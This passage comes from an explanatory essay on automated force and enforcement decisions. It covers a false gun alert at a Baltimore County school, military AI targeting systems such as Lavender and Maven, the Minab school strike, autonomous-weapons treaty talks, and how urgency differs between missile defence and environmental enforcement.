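The rule adds up harm to different people, so an agency could justify burning a machine on 60% certainty by putting a high enough value on the forest. Rights are meant to prevent some of these trade-offs. International standards for police permit intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so an officer may not shoot a fleeing logger to save trees, even if the logger is certainly guilty.

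The probability is also hard to know. A detector's confidence score concerns what is in the image, whereas guilt depends on several further steps. If there is a 95% chance that the clearing is real, a 90% chance that a real clearing is illegal and a 90% chance that the agency has the right person, the probability of guilt is only

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77%

An agency that used the detector's 95% would believe it had passed the 90% threshold when it hadn't.

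Finally, the rule treats each case separately, but errors from one faulty record or program tend to come in groups. Suppose an outdated map mislabels 200 sites. An agency that acts on all of them in an hour makes 200 mistakes before anyone can complain. If it acted on ten a day, it might discover the problem after the first day and avoid the other 190.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025 an AI system at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district had connected the system, made by Omnilert, to more than 7,000 cameras. Guns are so rare at schools that even a very good detector will produce many false alerts. If each camera produced one false alert every ten years, the district would have about 700 a year.

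Baltimore County Public Schools had therefore arranged for people to review every alert before involving the police. Its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the alert came at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and an official from the county police had looked at the image and cancelled the alert.

But the system also sent alerts and cancellations to other staff to keep them informed. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, the principal did not know about the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

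The student told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. In an interview quoted by CNN, he said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The human review worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect, with three people reaching the right answer within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because their correction had no effect on what the principal and the police could do. By the time officers responded, the report described a suspicious person with a weapon and left out both its uncertain source and the fact that the reviewers had already rejected it.

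The district promised to add reminders about the alerts to annual training and told administrators to contact senior safety staff with any concerns. The police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These steps may help, but they depend on people remembering the right procedure while they believe a student has a gun. It would be safer to send alerts to principals only after a reviewer had confirmed them, or to have police dispatchers call the safety office while officers were on their way.

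### Military targets

Armies rarely publish error rates for their targeting systems. The best-known figures come from leaks and interviews.

For *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system of that name. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred and found it was right about 90% of the time. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

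If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who were not militants. Checking that a target is male can't catch most of those errors. By the decision rule, a strike at 90% certainty is justified only if killing someone wrongly identified is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. This calculation leaves out the relatives and neighbours whom a strike on a house may kill.

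The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. Katrina Manson reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. One operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. These figures predate the war with Iran and may not describe the system as it was in 2026.

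*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war. They hit one about every four minutes on average, but many officers worked at once, so this isn't the time spent on each review. If 99% of the targets had been legitimate, about 130 strikes would still have been mistakes.

Strikes on the first day, 28 February 2026, hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times investigation into how the mistake happened. The American target database listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but entered them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. Reviewers looked at the building several times, using seven-year-old images,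 but nobody updated its entry. Military procedure included an optional, more thorough check of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

Newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who relied on the old information would have had little reason to look for these changes and, like Michigan's investigators, could confirm only what was already in the record.

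Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, officials blamed human error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg's sources in an unpublished Pentagon review also listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates the finding by naming only AI. The accounts are still compatible, since Maven could have recommended the target from bad data and an officer could have approved it.

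There has been little redress. Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the US government had not formally accepted blame or released its findings, though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict.

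### The talks on autonomous weapons

At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for binding rules and warned that the risks had intensified, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

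The main conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia opposed one, and the conference can act only by consensus. The 128 member states instead asked a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate.

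Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are in the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules at the conference. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Many other governments reply that this law was written without automated targeting in mind.

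Even a binding treaty might not cover a case like Minab. UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. If an officer approved the strike, Maven was only an advisory tool and would fall outside that definition. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which could cover such a case, but only if they specify what the officer must be able to check.

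### When seconds matter

The best argument for letting a machine use force by itself comes from missile defence. A missile flying just above the waves may not come into a warship's view until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it would arrive in roughly 93 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 31. In that time the crew has to detect it, identify it and fire, perhaps against several missiles at once. If a person took a minute to review the decision, the ship and everyone on board could be lost.

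Other features of the case support automation. The target is normally an unmanned object, few harmless things fly straight at a warship at that speed, and the crew cannot impose a reversible hold instead. The crew can also decide in advance when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it covers.

Mistakes can happen even when people have the final say. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. They had very little time to decide and relied largely on the system's classification.

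Environmental enforcement is rarely so urgent, as these rough comparisons suggest.

| Event | Usual age of the detection | What another hour costs | What the agency can do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Seconds | Possibly the ship | Fire an interceptor |
| Oil slick | Often under an hour | Some of the evidence | Send an aircraft |
| Fishing vessel leaving national waters | Minutes to days | About 18 kilometres of distance at 10 knots | Radio the crew or send a patrol |
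| Forest clearing in progress | A day or more | About half a hectare | Send inspectors |
| Large methane leak | Days | About 1.4 tonnes of gas | Call the operator |

The forest figure is based on the assumption that a rancher clears 5 hectares in a ten-hour day. The methane figure is based on the smallest leak that analysts found with wide-area satellites in the 2023 blind test.

For forest clearing, most of the delay comes before and after the review. If an image is a day old when the alert arrives and inspectors need three days to reach the site, an hour of review adds about 1% to the total delay. The review can also happen while they travel.

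Oil slicks and fishing vessels are better candidates for an automatic response, because the oil disperses and the ship may leave. But the urgent task is to collect evidence or track the ship. A program could send a drone within minutes, and if the alert was false, the agency would lose only the cost of the flight. Sinking the vessel can wait until officers have boarded it and a court has heard the case.
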